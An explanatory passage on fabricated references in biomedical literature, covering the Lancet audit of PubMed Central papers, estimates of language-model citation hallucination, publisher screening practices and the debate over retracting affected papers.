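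Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, describe an audit of 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software worked in four steps:

1. It collected the references that carried a PubMed identification number, which were 97.1 million of 125.6 million.
2. It retrieved the PubMed or Crossref record for each number and compared it with the details in the citing paper.
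3. It used pattern rules and a language model to discard mismatches that came from formatting errors or shortened titles.
4. It searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified those it found in none of them as fabricated.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found the software right 91% of the time, so roughly 360 of the references may have been flagged by mistake. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

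The *Lancet* audit probably missed most fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives, whether or not the references had an identification number. As in the marker-word studies, they measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT, and attributed the excess to language models. In PubMed Central, the excess had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. The audit's figures for late 2025 imply that about 0.013% of the references it checked were fabricated, a twentieth of that rate.

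Much of that difference probably arises because the *Lancet* audit excluded every reference without a valid identification number, which invented references often lack. The higher estimate may also be somewhat too high if authors now cite more real works that the databases do not cover.

Journals currently catch few nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published versions.

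A flagged reference is far easier to resolve than a flagged paragraph. An editor can search for the title in a minute, and an author can settle any dispute by sending the cited paper. Because false alarms are quick to correct, even software that is wrong 9% of the time can be useful. If a detector wrongly flags an author's prose, the author has no comparable way to prove the mistake.

AI authorship is also a poor guide to which papers contain fabricated references. At the rate for early 2026, the *Lancet* audit would find a fabricated reference in about 36 of every 10,000 papers. If 8,900 of the 10,000 had AI help, including all 36, the audit would find one in only about one AI-assisted paper in 250. The true share is higher because the audit misses many fabricated references, but an editor who investigated every AI-assisted paper would still spend most of the time on papers with real references.

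An invented reference doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the text, either. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit could not determine the cause, and it also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). But language models remain a likely source. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web access to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. The five models from 2026 made one up in 35% of their responses. Models that can search the web may do better.

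### What happens after a journal finds a fabricated reference

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the work. Many publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit.

Some publishers now check references before publication. Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with suspicious references back to authors and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion of the references are suspicious, according to a spokesperson quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). PLOS was exploring a system for screening references across its journals. Elsevier warns authors that fabricated references may lead to rejection. It also uses AI tools for research integrity checks,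 though its policy does not specify whether these include a detector for AI-written text. The preprint server arXiv has introduced sanctions for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

Editors disagree about whether to retract published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of JAMA Network journals, argue for retracting any such paper, because authors are responsible for all of its content and the threat of retraction would make them check it. David Resnik of the National Institutes of Health would retract only if the invented reference matters to the results. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, similarly prefers a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. That describes many of the affected papers, since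 91% had only one or two, though one paper had 18 among its 30 references.

PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to investigate. Journals have even more reason not to automatically treat a detector's score as misconduct, since AI-written wording is compatible with careful work, whereas a fabricated reference at least shows that the authors failed to check a source.

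Reference checks can also miss errors. Software that checks only titles will accept a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors, a common error in the experiment with 26 models. When a model cited a real paper and gave a working identification number, it listed the authors correctly only 52% of the time. Otherwise, it typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Comparing the whole reference with the database record would catch this.

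A real and correctly listed paper may also fail to support the claim it is cited for, and for now someone has to read the paper to find out. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented references and much harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".
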